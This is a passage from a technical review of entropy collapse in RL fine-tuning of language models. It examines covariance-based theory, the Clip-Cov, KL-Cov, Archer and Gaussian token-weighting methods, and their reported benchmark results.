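| Predicted entropy change, step size 0.1 | −0.0312 | +0.0150 |
| Exact entropy change | −0.0315 | +0.0151 |
| Covariance, plain policy gradient | 0.099 | −0.032 |

The two theorems give the same direction of entropy change in both cases, but they can differ. With advantages of 0, 0.5 and −1, the natural version gives a covariance of 0.069, so entropy falls. The plain version gives −0.001, so entropy rises very slightly, because some of the second token's gain in probability now comes from the dominant first token.

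Clip-Cov and KL-Cov rely on the version of the covariance argument for the natural policy gradient, although that gradient is rarely used for language models because it requires too much computation. Cui and colleagues justify the choice by its resemblance to PPO, since both limit how far each step can move the policy. This is only an analogy, because PPO's clipping caps the change in a token's probability but does not cancel the factor p_a.

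### What the derivation assumes

The lemma treats the policy as a table with a separate logit for every token after every possible text. In a language model, all positions share the same parameters, so a step that makes "therefore" more likely in one proof also shifts probabilities in other texts. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the entropy change as the step size times the inner product of the gradients of the training objective and the entropy. This product reduces to a covariance like the one above for a table, but it is much more complicated for a transformer.

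The lemma also averages only over positions that the old policy reaches, but the updated model writes different responses. If it writes more connectives or longer calculations, average entropy can change just because the mix of positions has changed.

The approximation requires small steps, and Cui and colleagues used a learning rate of only 5 × 10⁻⁷. If that were the η in the formula, a covariance of 1 would lower entropy by only 0.0001 over the first 200 steps, when their runs lost most of their entropy. The logits of a real model presumably move much further than those of a tabular policy, because each step changes billions of shared parameters and the Adam optimizer rescales each parameter's gradient. So the formula can at best predict the direction and relative size of the change in entropy.

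Clipping is another departure, because the tokens it removes from the update are mostly rare ones.

The theorems require the exact advantage of every token the model could have sampled, but GRPO estimates only one advantage per response. Cui and colleagues instead use a score that compares the tokens sampled at different positions across a batch. This score is not the covariance in either theorem.

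### The check on Qwen2.5-7B

Cui and colleagues tested the first theorem by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. They left out PPO's clipped objective and used each batch only to update the policy that had sampled it. They treated the prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action. For each prompt, they computed the covariance across the sampled responses, then averaged the results over the batch.

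The covariance was large early in training, when entropy fell fastest, and settled at a lower level as the fall slowed. It stayed positive throughout, which fits the continuing decline. When prompts were sorted into three groups by the model's accuracy, the easier ones had higher covariances. On an easy prompt the model's usual answer is right, so its likely responses have the higher advantages, while on a hard prompt a likely response is not reliably better than an unlikely one. If the theory is right, harder prompts should reduce entropy less per step.

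The paper's abstract states that the covariance and the entropy differences "matched exactly", but the evidence is two curves with similar shapes, and the paper gives no correlation coefficient. Many quantities change quickly at the start of training and then level off, so similar shapes are weak support. The covariance also had the predicted sign throughout, which is better evidence.

The quantity they measured also differs from the one in the theorem. The probability of a whole response is extremely small. For example, if the tokens of a 1,000-token answer have an average log-probability of −0.3, the answer's probability is e⁻³⁰⁰. They therefore divided each response's log-probability by its length. But the theorem concerns the next token at one position, and the derivation does not show that it holds for length-adjusted probabilities of whole responses.

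### The effect of a single drawn token

A later version of the theory does without the advantages of tokens that the model never drew. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, a different group from the one behind the entropy mask, calculated what happens when an update acts on one drawn token k. If only that token's logit changes, by an amount ε, then

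$$\Delta H \approx -\varepsilon S_k, \qquad S_k = p_k\,(H + \log p_k)$$

S_k is positive if p_k is greater than e^(−H) and negative if it is smaller. This threshold, one divided by the effective number of choices, is 0.45 in the three-token example. Raising the first token's logit lowers entropy, and raising either of the other two logits increases it. Lowering a logit has the opposite effect.

A GRPO step changes the other logits too, which adds a baseline to the formula. When the policy being trained is the one that drew the token,

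$$\Delta H \approx -\eta A\Big(S_k - \sum_j p_j S_j\Big)$$

The baseline shifts the threshold away from e^(−H). For example, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the 0.4 token is just above e^(−H) ≈ 0.39, but rewarding it in a GRPO step raises entropy. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise splits a sampled token's effect on entropy into its advantage and a factor that depends only on the token and the distribution.

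In the three-token example where the first token is right, this formula implies that the reward lowers entropy by 0.042η each time the model draws that token. The penalty lowers entropy by about 0.23η each time the model draws one of the others. The model draws the wrong tokens only 30% of the time, but they account for 70% of the expected fall. Most of the fall here therefore comes from making unlikely tokens even less likely, although entropy collapse is often pictured as a model growing surer of a favoured token.

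The formula also explains how a few tokens could have such a large effect on entropy. When the model is split 60% to 40% between two tokens, drawing and rewarding the likelier one lowers entropy by about 0.078ηA. When the split is 99.87% to 0.13%, doing the same lowers entropy by only 0.00002ηA, about 3,500 times less. The model was at least that certain at about half of the positions in the Qwen3-8B responses described earlier. Most draws therefore barely affect entropy, and the change comes mainly from draws at uncertain positions and occasional unlikely draws elsewhere.

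Wang, Xie and colleagues prove that the term in brackets averages to zero over the tokens the model might draw, whatever the entropy of the position, so it does not follow that training at uncertain positions lowers entropy. A position's entropy affects how large the change can be, but the direction of the change depends on which token the model draws and whether the response has a positive advantage. When they discuss the entropy mask, however, they suggest that the term is likely to be positive for high-entropy tokens, which is hard to reconcile with their proof.

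### Tests of the theory in training

Researchers still disagree about how well the theory describes real training. Hao, Wang and colleagues write in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* that the mechanisms behind entropy-control methods remain poorly understood. Two groups that tested the theory's predictions got different results.

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested how the sign of S_k affects entropy by changing which tokens they trained on. In rewarded responses, training only on tokens with positive S_k lowered entropy, and training only on those with negative S_k raised it. The pattern reversed in penalized responses. All four results, from a real model with shared parameters, match the theory. This is stronger evidence than a pair of similar curves because they intervened on the supposed cause and observed the effect.

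Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in five set-ups and compared both of Cui and colleagues' covariances with the fall in entropy during training. One set-up used a single update per batch, which comes closest to the theory's assumptions. The rank correlations were generally weak. Jin and colleagues suspect that the optimizer is the reason, since the derivation assumes plain gradient steps and they trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam.

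The two results are compatible. Removing every token with one sign of S_k is a large intervention, and its effect can build up over many steps. The covariance in a single batch and the change in entropy from one step to the next are both noisy estimates. The theory may therefore be right about which kinds of tokens lower entropy but of little use for predicting how entropy changes at a particular step.

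Another experiment by Jin and colleagues is harder to explain with the covariance formula. The model's entropy was about 0.37 before training. It fell to 0.015 when the model was trained only on tokens with positive or zero advantages, and rose to 0.88 when it was trained only on tokens with negative or zero advantages. They conclude that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of entropy collapse. But raising the probability of right answers amounts to lowering that of wrong ones, so on average both kinds of training should push the policy in the same direction. Training on wrong answers does give more weight to easy prompts, but Cui and colleagues found the highest covariance on those prompts, so entropy should if anything have fallen faster.

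Clipping is a likely reason for the difference. Jin and colleagues made four updates per batch in these runs, enough for token probabilities to reach the clipping limits. When training uses only right answers, the upper limit lowers entropy by cutting off rewards to rare tokens that would have raised it. The lower limit has the opposite effect when training uses only wrong answers, because it cuts off penalties on rare tokens that would have lowered entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy* attributes the same effects to the two limits.

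Their other runs with four updates per batch also show how much clipping matters. When they trained on all tokens, entropy ended at 0.018 under the usual limits, 0.067 without clipping and 0.54 with clip-higher. But clipping can't be the whole cause of the collapse, because entropy still fell well below its starting value without clipping, both in this run and in Cui and colleagues' check on Qwen2.5-7B.

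## Clip-Cov and KL-Cov: how they work and what their authors found

If entropy falls because tokens with high probabilities also tend to have high advantages, an algorithm could preserve entropy by limiting updates from the tokens that contribute most to this pattern. Cui and colleagues built two methods on this idea. Both score every sampled token, select a very small number of high-scoring tokens and leave the rest of the update unchanged. Clip-Cov removes the selected tokens from the update, while KL-Cov penalizes changes in their probabilities.

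### The token covariance score

In a batch of N sampled tokens, the score of token i is

$$C_i = \Big(\log p_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\log p_j\Big)\Big(A_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}A_j\Big)$$

where p_i is the probability that the policy assigns to the token and A_i is its advantage. The first bracket is positive if the token's log-probability is above the batch average, and the second is positive if its advantage is. The product is therefore positive for likely tokens in right answers and for unlikely tokens in wrong ones. Averaged over the batch, it is the ordinary covariance between log-probability and advantage.

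Cui and colleagues calculated the scores for Qwen2.5-7B at the first training step and found them extremely skewed. The mean scores in the table below are theirs. Each contribution is the group's mean score multiplied by its share of the tokens.

| Tokens, ranked by score | Mean score | Contribution to the batch average |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.02% | 5.654 | 0.0011 |
| Top 0.2% | 3.112 | 0.0062 |
| Top 2% | 1.385 | 0.0277 |
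| Top 20% | 0.351 | 0.0702 |
| Top 50% | 0.152 | 0.0760 |
| All | 0.003 | 0.003 |

They conclude that a few outlier tokens play the dominant part in triggering entropy collapse. Each outlier has a much larger covariance than a typical token, but together the top 0.02% of tokens supply only about 1.5% of the top half's contribution to the batch average. That average is small because the bottom half contributes about −0.073, which cancels nearly all of the top half's 0.076.

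This near-cancellation may explain how such a small intervention can have a large effect. Removing the contribution of the top 0.2% would change the average score from +0.003 to −0.003. *STARE* (2026) derives a similar result for the tokens' actual effects on entropy. Reweighting a group of tokens alters the batch's total entropy change in proportion to that group's contribution, so a small group can reverse the sign of the total if the other contributions nearly cancel.

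### Clip-Cov

The pseudo-code for Clip-Cov adds a few lines to the usual PPO loss:

1. For every token, compute the probability ratio r_i and the two usual PPO terms, one with clipping and one without.
2. Compute the scores C_i.
3. Multiply the number of tokens by 0.0002 and round down. This is the number of tokens to remove.
4. List the tokens with scores between 1 and 5, and draw that number from the list at random.
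5. Detach the drawn tokens, which means treating their loss as a constant, so that they contribute nothing to the gradient.
6. Average the loss over all N tokens, including the detached ones.

As with the entropy mask, the divisor does not change, so the remaining tokens keep their usual weight. Cui and colleagues sampled 8 responses to each of 256 prompts in each round. If responses averaged 1,000 tokens, a round would contain about 2 million tokens, and Clip-Cov would remove about 410 of them.

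Most high-scoring tokens therefore stay in the update. In the table above, tokens between the top 0.2% and the top 2% average about 1.19, so probably between 1% and 2% of all tokens score above 1. Clip-Cov removes only one in every 50 to 100 of these high-scoring tokens. It also never removes a token that scores above 5, even though the top 0.02% of tokens average more than 5. Cui and colleagues do not explain this upper limit.

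### KL-Cov

KL-Cov ranks all tokens by score and selects the highest, without a random draw. The selected share is 0.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.02% for the 32-billion-parameter model. Writing K for the selected tokens, the objective is

$$J_{\mathrm{KL\text{-}Cov}} = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{i} r_i A_i - \beta\sum_{i\in K} D_i\Big]$$

with β set to 1. In the paper's formula, D_i is the KL divergence between the policy that sampled the responses and the current policy at that position. The penalty thus ties the model to its own state at the start of the round, whereas GRPO's optional penalty ties it to a frozen reference model.

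The pseudo-code uses a different penalty, the absolute log-ratio:

$$D_i = |\log r_i|$$

The absolute log-ratio can be far larger than the KL divergence. If a token's probability falls from 1% to 0.9% and the other tokens gain in proportion, the KL divergence is about 0.00005, but the absolute log-ratio is 0.105, nearly 2,000 times as much.

The absolute log-ratio also has a gradient of constant size, since its derivative with respect to the token's log-probability is +1 or −1 however small the change has been. If a selected token has an advantage of −1 and its probability has just started to fall, the ordinary update pushes its log-probability down with a strength of about 1 and the penalty pushes it up with a strength of 1, so the two nearly cancel. If the advantage is −0.58, the penalty is stronger and moves the probability back towards its old value. If the advantage is −2.65, the penalty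 offsets only about 38% of the downward push. For many tokens, KL-Cov therefore has much the same effect as removing them from the update.

The penalty takes effect only from the second of the eight updates in a round. During the first, all ratios are still 1, where the absolute value has no unique derivative, and training software normally sets the derivative to zero.

KL-Cov's pseudo-code also omits PPO's clipping, which Clip-Cov's pseudo-code keeps. KL-Cov therefore differs from GRPO in two ways, and removing the clip can raise entropy on its own, as it did for Jin and colleagues. But their KL-Cov run ended with about three times the entropy of their run without clipping, so the missing clip probably doesn't fully explain KL-Cov's higher entropy.

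### From the theorem to the score

Cui and colleagues state that the expected value of the score is the covariance in their theorem for the natural policy gradient. But the theorem compares all the tokens that the model could write at one position, while the score compares tokens that it did write at many different positions. For a large batch sampled from the current policy, the average score is the sum of two parts:

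$$\mathrm{Cov}(\log p, A) = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim p(\cdot\mid s)}(\log p_a, A_a)\Big] + \mathrm{Cov}_s\big(-H_s,\ \bar{A}_s\big)$$

The first part is the theorem's covariance, averaged over positions s. The second part compares positions with each other, using the entropy H_s at each position and the average advantage Ā_s of responses that pass through it. It is positive if the model is more certain while writing right answers than while writing wrong ones, even if no single choice of token affects the outcome. In that case the average score is positive, but the theorem predicts no change in entropy.

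Models seem to be more certain in their right answers. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* compared right and wrong responses to the same questions in 12 cases, covering several training methods and two model sizes. Token entropy was higher in the wrong responses in all 12, and the confidence interval ruled out equal entropy in 10. A gap of only 0.006 in average log-probability between right and wrong responses would account for the average score of 0.003, if half the responses were right, all were the same length, and advantages were +1 for right responses and −1 for wrong ones.

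*Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) objects to comparing tokens' entropy or covariance across a whole batch, because average entropy varies so much between responses. When the researchers set an entropy threshold at the batch's 80th percentile, as few as 4.34% of the tokens in low-entropy responses exceeded it. The covariance score has the same problem because it compares a token's log-probability with the batch average rather than with what is normal for the token's own response.

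Hao and colleagues tested the batch covariance as an estimate of changes in token entropy during GRPO training. For three models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, its correlation with the measured changes was about 0 to 0.05, and its rank correlation was 0.04 to 0.08. Their own estimate, which includes the entropy at each position, reached rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.72. They were promoting a rival method, but Jin and colleagues also found weak correlations.

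The original lemma predicts entropy changes much better. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* applied it to the full vocabulary, using the observed changes in logits between successive checkpoints. The lemma correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of 44 cases, and the correlation between predicted and observed changes was 0.97. This confirms the step from logits to entropy but does not test the step from advantages to logits, on which the score also depends.

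### Which tokens score high

Clip-Cov and KL-Cov are usually said to restrain likely tokens in successful responses. verl's *Recipe* (2025), an open-source training library's documentation page on the two methods, attributes falling entropy to actions with high probability and high advantage. Cui and colleagues briefly mention, when discussing the theorem, that unlikely actions with low advantages also reduce entropy. They do not report which of these two kinds of token their methods select.

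A log-probability cannot exceed 0, so a likely token's log-probability can be only slightly above the batch average, while an unlikely token's can be far below it. Suppose the average advantage is 0 and the average log-probability is −0.4. That log-probability is realistic early in training, because the average log-probability of sampled tokens is roughly minus the average entropy, and the model that Jin and colleagues trained started with an entropy of about 0.37.

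With eight responses per prompt, the only right answer in a group has an advantage of 2.65, the highest possible. A token with a probability of nearly 100% in that answer scores 0.4 × 2.65, or about 1.06. A token with a probability of 1% and an advantage of −1 scores (−4.6 + 0.4) × (−1), or about 4.2. The next table shows the probabilities at which a token scores above 1.

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right answer | Probability needed in a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer | Probability needed in a wrong answer |
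|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | above 97.8% | −0.38 | below 4.8% |
| 2 | +1.73 | impossible | −0.58 | below 11.9% |
| 4 | +1.00 | impossible | −1.00 | below 24.7% |
| 6 | +0.58 | impossible | −1.73 | below 37.6% |
| 7 | +0.38 | impossible | −2.65 | below 45.9% |

Under these assumptions, almost all the tokens KL-Cov selects at 7B must be unlikely tokens in wrong answers. The top 0.2% of tokens have an average score of 3.112, about three times the maximum for a token in a right answer. A near-certain token could reach that score only if the batch's average log-probability were about −1.18.

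The arithmetic is less decisive for Clip-Cov because its lower limit of 1 is close to the maximum of 1.06. Near-certain tokens are very common, so many tokens from the only right answer in a group could enter the draw if the average log-probability is −0.4 or lower, but none can if the average is slightly higher. The maximum also falls to 0.99, below the limit, if the software divides by seven instead of eight when computing the standard deviation. As entropy drops, the average log-probability rises and the maximum shrinks. At an average of −0.2, the maximum is 0.53, so only unlikely tokens in wrong answers can enter the draw.

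*Not All Entropy Is Equal* supports this picture, noting that large positive covariances can also come from unlikely tokens that the update pushes down. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, it found that the top 1% of sampled tokens accounted for 9.9% of the total positive covariance in correct responses and 91.8% in incorrect ones. This is consistent with the covariance coming from many near-certain tokens with similar values in correct responses and from a few unlikely tokens in incorrect ones. However, the top 1% was selected separately for correct and incorrect responses, so the figures do not show which contribute more overall.

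Hao and colleagues likewise say that training lowers entropy when it penalizes unlikely tokens in wrong answers. They list one other way, which is rewarding likely tokens in right answers. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) derives the same formula as Wang, Xie and colleagues for how a single drawn token affects entropy, and proves that the formula's baseline is never negative. Penalizing any token with a probability below e^(−H) therefore lowers entropy, at least for small steps.

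Jin and colleagues, who attribute entropy collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages, tested a random counterpart to Clip-Cov that removes tokens only from rewarded responses. The arithmetic suggests that few of the tokens Clip-Cov targets are in those responses.

By this arithmetic, the two methods mostly keep rare choices in failed attempts from becoming rarer still, and do less to stop the model from growing more confident in its successes. That doesn't mean they target the wrong tokens, because in the earlier example with three tokens, most of the expected fall in entropy came from penalizing the unlikely ones. But a rare token in a wrong answer may be the start of a good idea that later went wrong, or it may be the mistake itself, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

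Nor does a high score always mean a large effect on entropy. For three tokens with an advantage of −1, the formula of Wang, Xie and colleagues gives these results, where η is the step size:

| Token in a wrong answer | Score | Fall in entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% token, with one alternative at 99% | 4.2 | 0.090η |
| 40% token, with one alternative at 60% | 0.52 | 0.117η |
| 1% token, one of 100 equally likely tokens | 4.2 | 0 |

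The 40% token lowers entropy more than the first 1% token, although its score is an eighth as high. The two 1% tokens have the same score, but only one of them lowers entropy. The score does not reflect these differences because it does not include the entropy at the token's position.

### Results on seven mathematics tests

Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on the DAPO mathematics problems. They made eight updates per round, discarded prompts whose responses were all right or all wrong, and limited responses to 8,192 tokens. The baselines were plain GRPO and GRPO with clip-higher at 0.28. For AIME and AMC, they averaged accuracy over 32 sampled answers per problem. For the other tests, they generated one answer per problem, always taking the most probable token. Scores are in percent.

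| Test | 7B GRPO | 7B clip-higher | 7B Clip-Cov | 7B KL-Cov | 32B GRPO | 32B clip-higher | 32B Clip-Cov | 32B KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 21.2 | 18.1 | 22.1 | 22.6 | 21.8 | 35.6 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.6 | 11.5 | 15.8 | 12.9 | 16.2 | 22.3 | 22.7 | 30.8 |
| AMC | 58.7 | 56.6 | 58.2 | 61.4 | 69.7 | 69.5 | 67.2 | 74.5 |
| MATH500 | 78.8 | 79.2 | 80.4 | 80.8 | 84.2 | 77.2 | 87.0 | 84.6 |
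| OMNI-MATH | 27.9 | 29.8 | 30.5 | 29.1 | 35.2 | 35.1 | 42.0 | 39.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 40.7 | 43.3 | 44.1 | 42.6 | 43.6 | 42.5 | 57.2 | 49.0 |
| Minerva | 36.7 | 40.4 | 41.1 | 38.2 | 45.5 | 43.0 | 46.0 | 46.3 |
| Published average | 38.6 | 38.8 | 40.4 | 40.6 | 45.8 | 47.2 | 50.3 | 52.2 |
| Plain mean of the seven scores | 39.1 | 39.8 | 41.7 | 41.1 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 50.6 | 51.6 |

The published averages do not match the unweighted means of the seven scores, and the paper gives no weighting that would explain the difference. KL-Cov gains 2.0 points over GRPO at 7B and 6.4 at 32B by either measure. Clip-Cov gains 1.8 and 4.5 points by the published averages but 2.7 and 5.5 by the unweighted means, which put it ahead of KL-Cov at 7B instead of slightly behind.

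KL-Cov scored higher than GRPO on every benchmark at both model sizes. Clip-Cov scored below GRPO on AMC, by 0.5 points at 7B and 2.5 at 32B, although Cui and colleagues claim improvements for both methods on all benchmarks. At 32B, Clip-Cov also scored below clip-higher on AMC and, by 3.3 points, on AIME 2024. At 7B, KL-Cov scored below clip-higher on OMNI-MATH, OlympiadBench and Minerva.

KL-Cov's gains at 32B are the largest, at 15.0 points on AIME 2024 and 14.6 on AIME 2025. Each AIME score is based on 960 answers, so the standard error of a difference between two scores is at most 2.3 points for a fixed set of problems. Random variation in the sampled answers therefore cannot explain these gains, but it could explain the gains of about 1 point on AIME 2024 at 7B. On MATH500 at 7B, Clip-Cov's lead of 1.6 points over GRPO is a difference of eight problems out of 500.

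At 32B, clip-higher achieved much of KL-Cov's gain on AIME 2024, scoring within 1.2 points of it. But clip-higher scored 7 points below GRPO on MATH500, and Cui and colleagues report that its training became unstable after early progress and that its accuracy levelled off and then declined. KL-Cov's advantage over clip-higher is clearest on AIME 2025, where it scored 8.5 points higher.

They attribute the larger gains at 32B to the bigger model's greater potential from pretraining, which it can use once entropy collapse no longer limits its exploration. This resembles the explanation for the entropy mask's larger gains in bigger models, but has even less evidence behind it, since only two model sizes were tested. The 32B baseline was also weak. It scored 21.8% on AIME 2024, while the DAPO team's plain GRPO run on a Qwen model of the same size scored 30%. KL-Cov's 36.8% is also well below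 the full DAPO system's 50%. The scores are not directly comparable because the DAPO team allowed responses two and a half times as long, but a weak baseline leaves more room for any method to improve the score.

The methods may also have been tuned unevenly. Cui and colleagues applied KL-Cov to a share of tokens ten times larger at 7B than at 32B, without explaining how they chose the shares, but kept the clip-higher limit the same at both sizes. They report one score per method and no error bars, so it is unclear how much a second training run would differ.

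### How the settings control entropy

Both methods kept entropy well above GRPO's throughout training. When GRPO's entropy had levelled off near its minimum, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times higher. Responses also grew longer than under GRPO, as they did with the entropy mask, so the extra length may explain part of the accuracy gain.

In tests on the 7B model, entropy rose when Clip-Cov removed more tokens or KL-Cov used a larger penalty coefficient β. Entropy was steadier under KL-Cov, which Cui and colleagues suggest may make it the better choice for stable training. These settings influence entropy only indirectly, so reaching a target such as 0.3 requires finding the right share of tokens or coefficient by trial. The best level of entropy is also unknown, since Cui and colleagues observed no relationship between the entropy they induced and accuracy.

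They describe clip-higher as a less precise version of the same idea, because the unlikely tokens it adds to the update have low covariance scores. But the added tokens had an average score of about −0.03. With the batch averages assumed earlier, a token with a probability of 1% and an advantage of +1 would score −4.2, so most of the added tokens were probably not very rare.

### Results from other groups

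*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning after pretraining, reports that Clip-Cov worked where earlier attempts at entropy control had failed. The training was agentic, meaning the model acts over several steps instead of only writing an answer. With the original settings, entropy fluctuated at first and then declined slowly from about 0.73 to 0.64. The account also warns against confusing the original settings with a later default of 0.001 for the share of tokens and 0.6 for the lower limit. That default removes five times as many tokens and can select tokens with lower scores.

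Jin and colleagues reproduced the effect on entropy but not the gain in average accuracy. In their runs with four updates per batch, entropy ended at 0.209 with Clip-Cov and 0.197 with KL-Cov, compared with 0.018 with GRPO. Average accuracy over five mathematics tests, with 64 samples per problem, was 45.0% for both GRPO and Clip-Cov and 43.5% for KL-Cov. But both methods improved pass@64, from 71.3% with GRPO to 75.8% with Clip-Cov and 74.4% with KL-Cov.

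*Not All Entropy Is Equal* found that the better method depended on model size. On five mathematics tests, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 24.4% with GRPO, 27.8% with Clip-Cov and 23.4% with KL-Cov. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 31.7% with GRPO, 28.6% with Clip-Cov and 35.7% with KL-Cov. Each method had only one run, so the reversal may be due to chance.

The 7B score for Clip-Cov comes from a checkpoint saved before the run broke down. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and stayed near zero. The model's responses ran up to the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. During the breakdown, most updates had no differences in reward and no tokens for Clip-Cov to remove. If every response in a batch fails, the advantages are all zero, so the covariance scores are too, and Clip-Cov cannot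 help the model recover.

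## The case for weighting tokens instead of excluding them

The entropy mask and Clip-Cov make a yes-or-no decision about each token. With the threshold of 0.672 that Wang and colleagues measured on Qwen3-8B, a position with an entropy of 0.68 would count in full and one with 0.66 would not count at all. Clip-Cov removes some high-scoring tokens at random and leaves others with the same score in the update. Critics object that such cut-offs are arbitrary and that the discarded tokens still carry useful information. They would rather train on every token but vary the strength of the update. In the notation used for DAPO, each token's clipped term gets a weight w:

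$$J_w = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{n_1+\dots+n_G}\sum_{i}\sum_{t} w_{i,t}\,L_{i,t}\Big]$$

Ordinary DAPO gives every token a weight of 1, and the entropy mask gives each token a weight of either 0 or 1. A weighting method can use a continuous range of weights, or it can leave the weights alone and change how far each token's probability may move.

### Separate limits for confident and uncertain positions

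*Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*, from Kuaishou Technology and Tsinghua University, takes the second route with a method called Archer. Within each response, Archer ranks the positions by entropy and splits off the top 20%. It trains on both groups in the same step but sets different clipping limits ε and different weights β for a KL penalty towards the frozen starting model:

$$J_{\mathrm{Archer}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{n_1+\dots+n_G}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\Big(\min\big(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},1-\epsilon_{i,t},1+\epsilon_{i,t})A_i\big)-\beta_{i,t}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)\Big]$$

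$$(\epsilon_{i,t},\ \beta_{i,t}) = \begin{cases}(0.5,\ 0) & \text{if } H_{i,t}\ge\tau_i\\ (0.2,\ 0.001) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here τ_i is the 80th percentile of entropy in response i. In a right answer, a token's probability can grow from 10% to 15% before the token stops contributing if its position is among the 20% most uncertain, but only to 12% if its position is among the other 80%.

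The Archer team think that low-entropy tokens mostly carry factual knowledge and basic skills, which should change little, while high-entropy tokens organize the reasoning and should be freer to change. Masking the low-entropy tokens doesn't guarantee that they stay stable, because updates at the high-entropy positions can still shift their probabilities, and the masked objective has no term that counters this. Archer's KL penalty counters such shifts. The team's own objection to masking is that high- and low-entropy tokens alternate and depend on each other, so training only one group impairs learning in the other.

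They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to reason from a larger model's answers. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 53.5% with DAPO and 59.1% with Archer. The scores were 42.1% and 48.7% on AIME 2024, and 28.6% and 33.8% on AIME 2025. Each AIME score covers 1,920 answers, so the standard error of a difference is at most 1.6 points for a fixed set of problems, and sampling luck cannot explain these gains. With 64 attempts at each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, the model trained with Archer solved 21 at least once, compared with 17 for DAPO and 19 for the model before either training. A separate model trained on code with Archer scored 3.4 and 2.6 points higher than DAPO on two sets of LiveCodeBench problems.

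The team ran both Archer and DAPO on the same starting model, so the comparison is like for like in that respect. (The paper's revised version gives the same baseline scores under the name GRPO.) Their table also includes released models such as Nemotron-1.5B, which averaged 58.7%. Nemotron started from the same model but trained for 2,500 steps in eight stages, while Archer trained for 520 steps in one stage. Comparing Archer with Nemotron therefore compares whole training recipes and shows little about token weighting.

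To test whether low-entropy tokens need to take part in training, the team varied the clipping limit for those tokens and measured accuracy on LiveCodeBench. With the limit for high-entropy tokens held at 0.4, accuracy was 24.6% at a low-entropy limit of 0.1, 28.7% at 0.2 and 26.0% at 0.3. They take the drop at 0.1 as a sign that excluding low-entropy tokens entirely would hurt performance. However, a limit of zero would differ from a mask, because PPO's one-sided clipping still lets updates correct a token that has moved in the wrong direction. The revised version tests masking directly, and the masked run scored 66.0, slightly below Archer's 67.1.

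The other settings matter too:

| Setting varied | Accuracy on LiveCodeBench (avg@8, percent) |
|---|---|
| KL weight on low-entropy tokens: 0, 0.001, 0.005 | 26.6, 29.4, 26.2 |
| Clipping limit for high-entropy tokens: 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 27.7, 28.7, 29.4, 26.0 |

DAPO scored 26.0% on the same problems, so moving the high-entropy limit from 0.5 to 0.6 eliminated Archer's entire gain, although the paper describes the model as much less sensitive to this limit than to the one for low-entropy tokens. Without the KL penalty, entropy fell quickly and the model began to repeat itself. These results make a reasonable case for constraining low-entropy tokens, but Archer still sorts tokens by a cut-off at 20% and adds four more hyperparameters.

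### Shrinking extreme updates smoothly

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Extreme Tokens*, do without a cut-off. They start from the same token covariance score as Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, but turn it into a weight with a Gaussian kernel, the formula of the bell curve:

$$w_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{C_i^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \tilde{w}_i = \frac{N\,w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

C_i is the token's score, σ is the standard deviation of all the scores, and N is the number of tokens. The second step rescales the weights so that they average 1. Before rescaling, a token keeps 88% of its weight if its score is half a standard deviation from zero, 61% at one standard deviation, 14% at two and 1% at three. So the method only partly reduces the weight of moderately unusual tokens, but in effect excludes the most extreme ones.

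The Gaussian kernel squares the score, so the sign makes no difference. In the earlier examples, a token with 1% probability scored 4.2 in a wrong answer and −4.2 in a right one. Clip-Cov could remove only the first, while the kernel shrinks both equally. It therefore also shrinks the reward for a rare choice that worked, which clip-higher was meant to let through. Treating both signs alike suits a somewhat different problem from the entropy collapse that Cui and colleagues described. In the GRPO run that motivated the method, entropy fell to a low level and then rose to a high one. The most extreme 1% of scores were about equally large on both sides, at roughly 3.3 and −3.3, so restraining both makes sense if the aim is stable entropy.

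In the ACL 2026 abstract, Wang, Liu and colleagues call the method hyperparameter-free because σ comes from the data. σ doesn't need tuning between runs, which is an advantage over Archer. But setting the kernel's width to one standard deviation is also a choice. At twice that width, a token two standard deviations from zero would keep 61% of its weight instead of 14%.

They trained two models on 7,000 mathematics problems with GRPO, Clip-Cov and the Gaussian kernel. The scores are in percent.

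| Test (number of problems) | 1.5B GRPO | 1.5B Clip-Cov | 1.5B Gaussian | 7B GRPO | 7B Clip-Cov | 7B Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30) | 33.3 | 33.3 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| MATH500 (500) | 85.0 | 85.5 | 87.0 | 82.2 | 82.4 | 82.8 |
| AMC 2023 (40) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 77.5 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 62.5 |
| Minerva (272) | 27.2 | 29.0 | 29.8 | 33.1 | 32.4 | 32.0 |
| OlympiadBench (675) | 49.9 | 50.0 | 52.0 | 40.3 | 41.3 | 42.7 |
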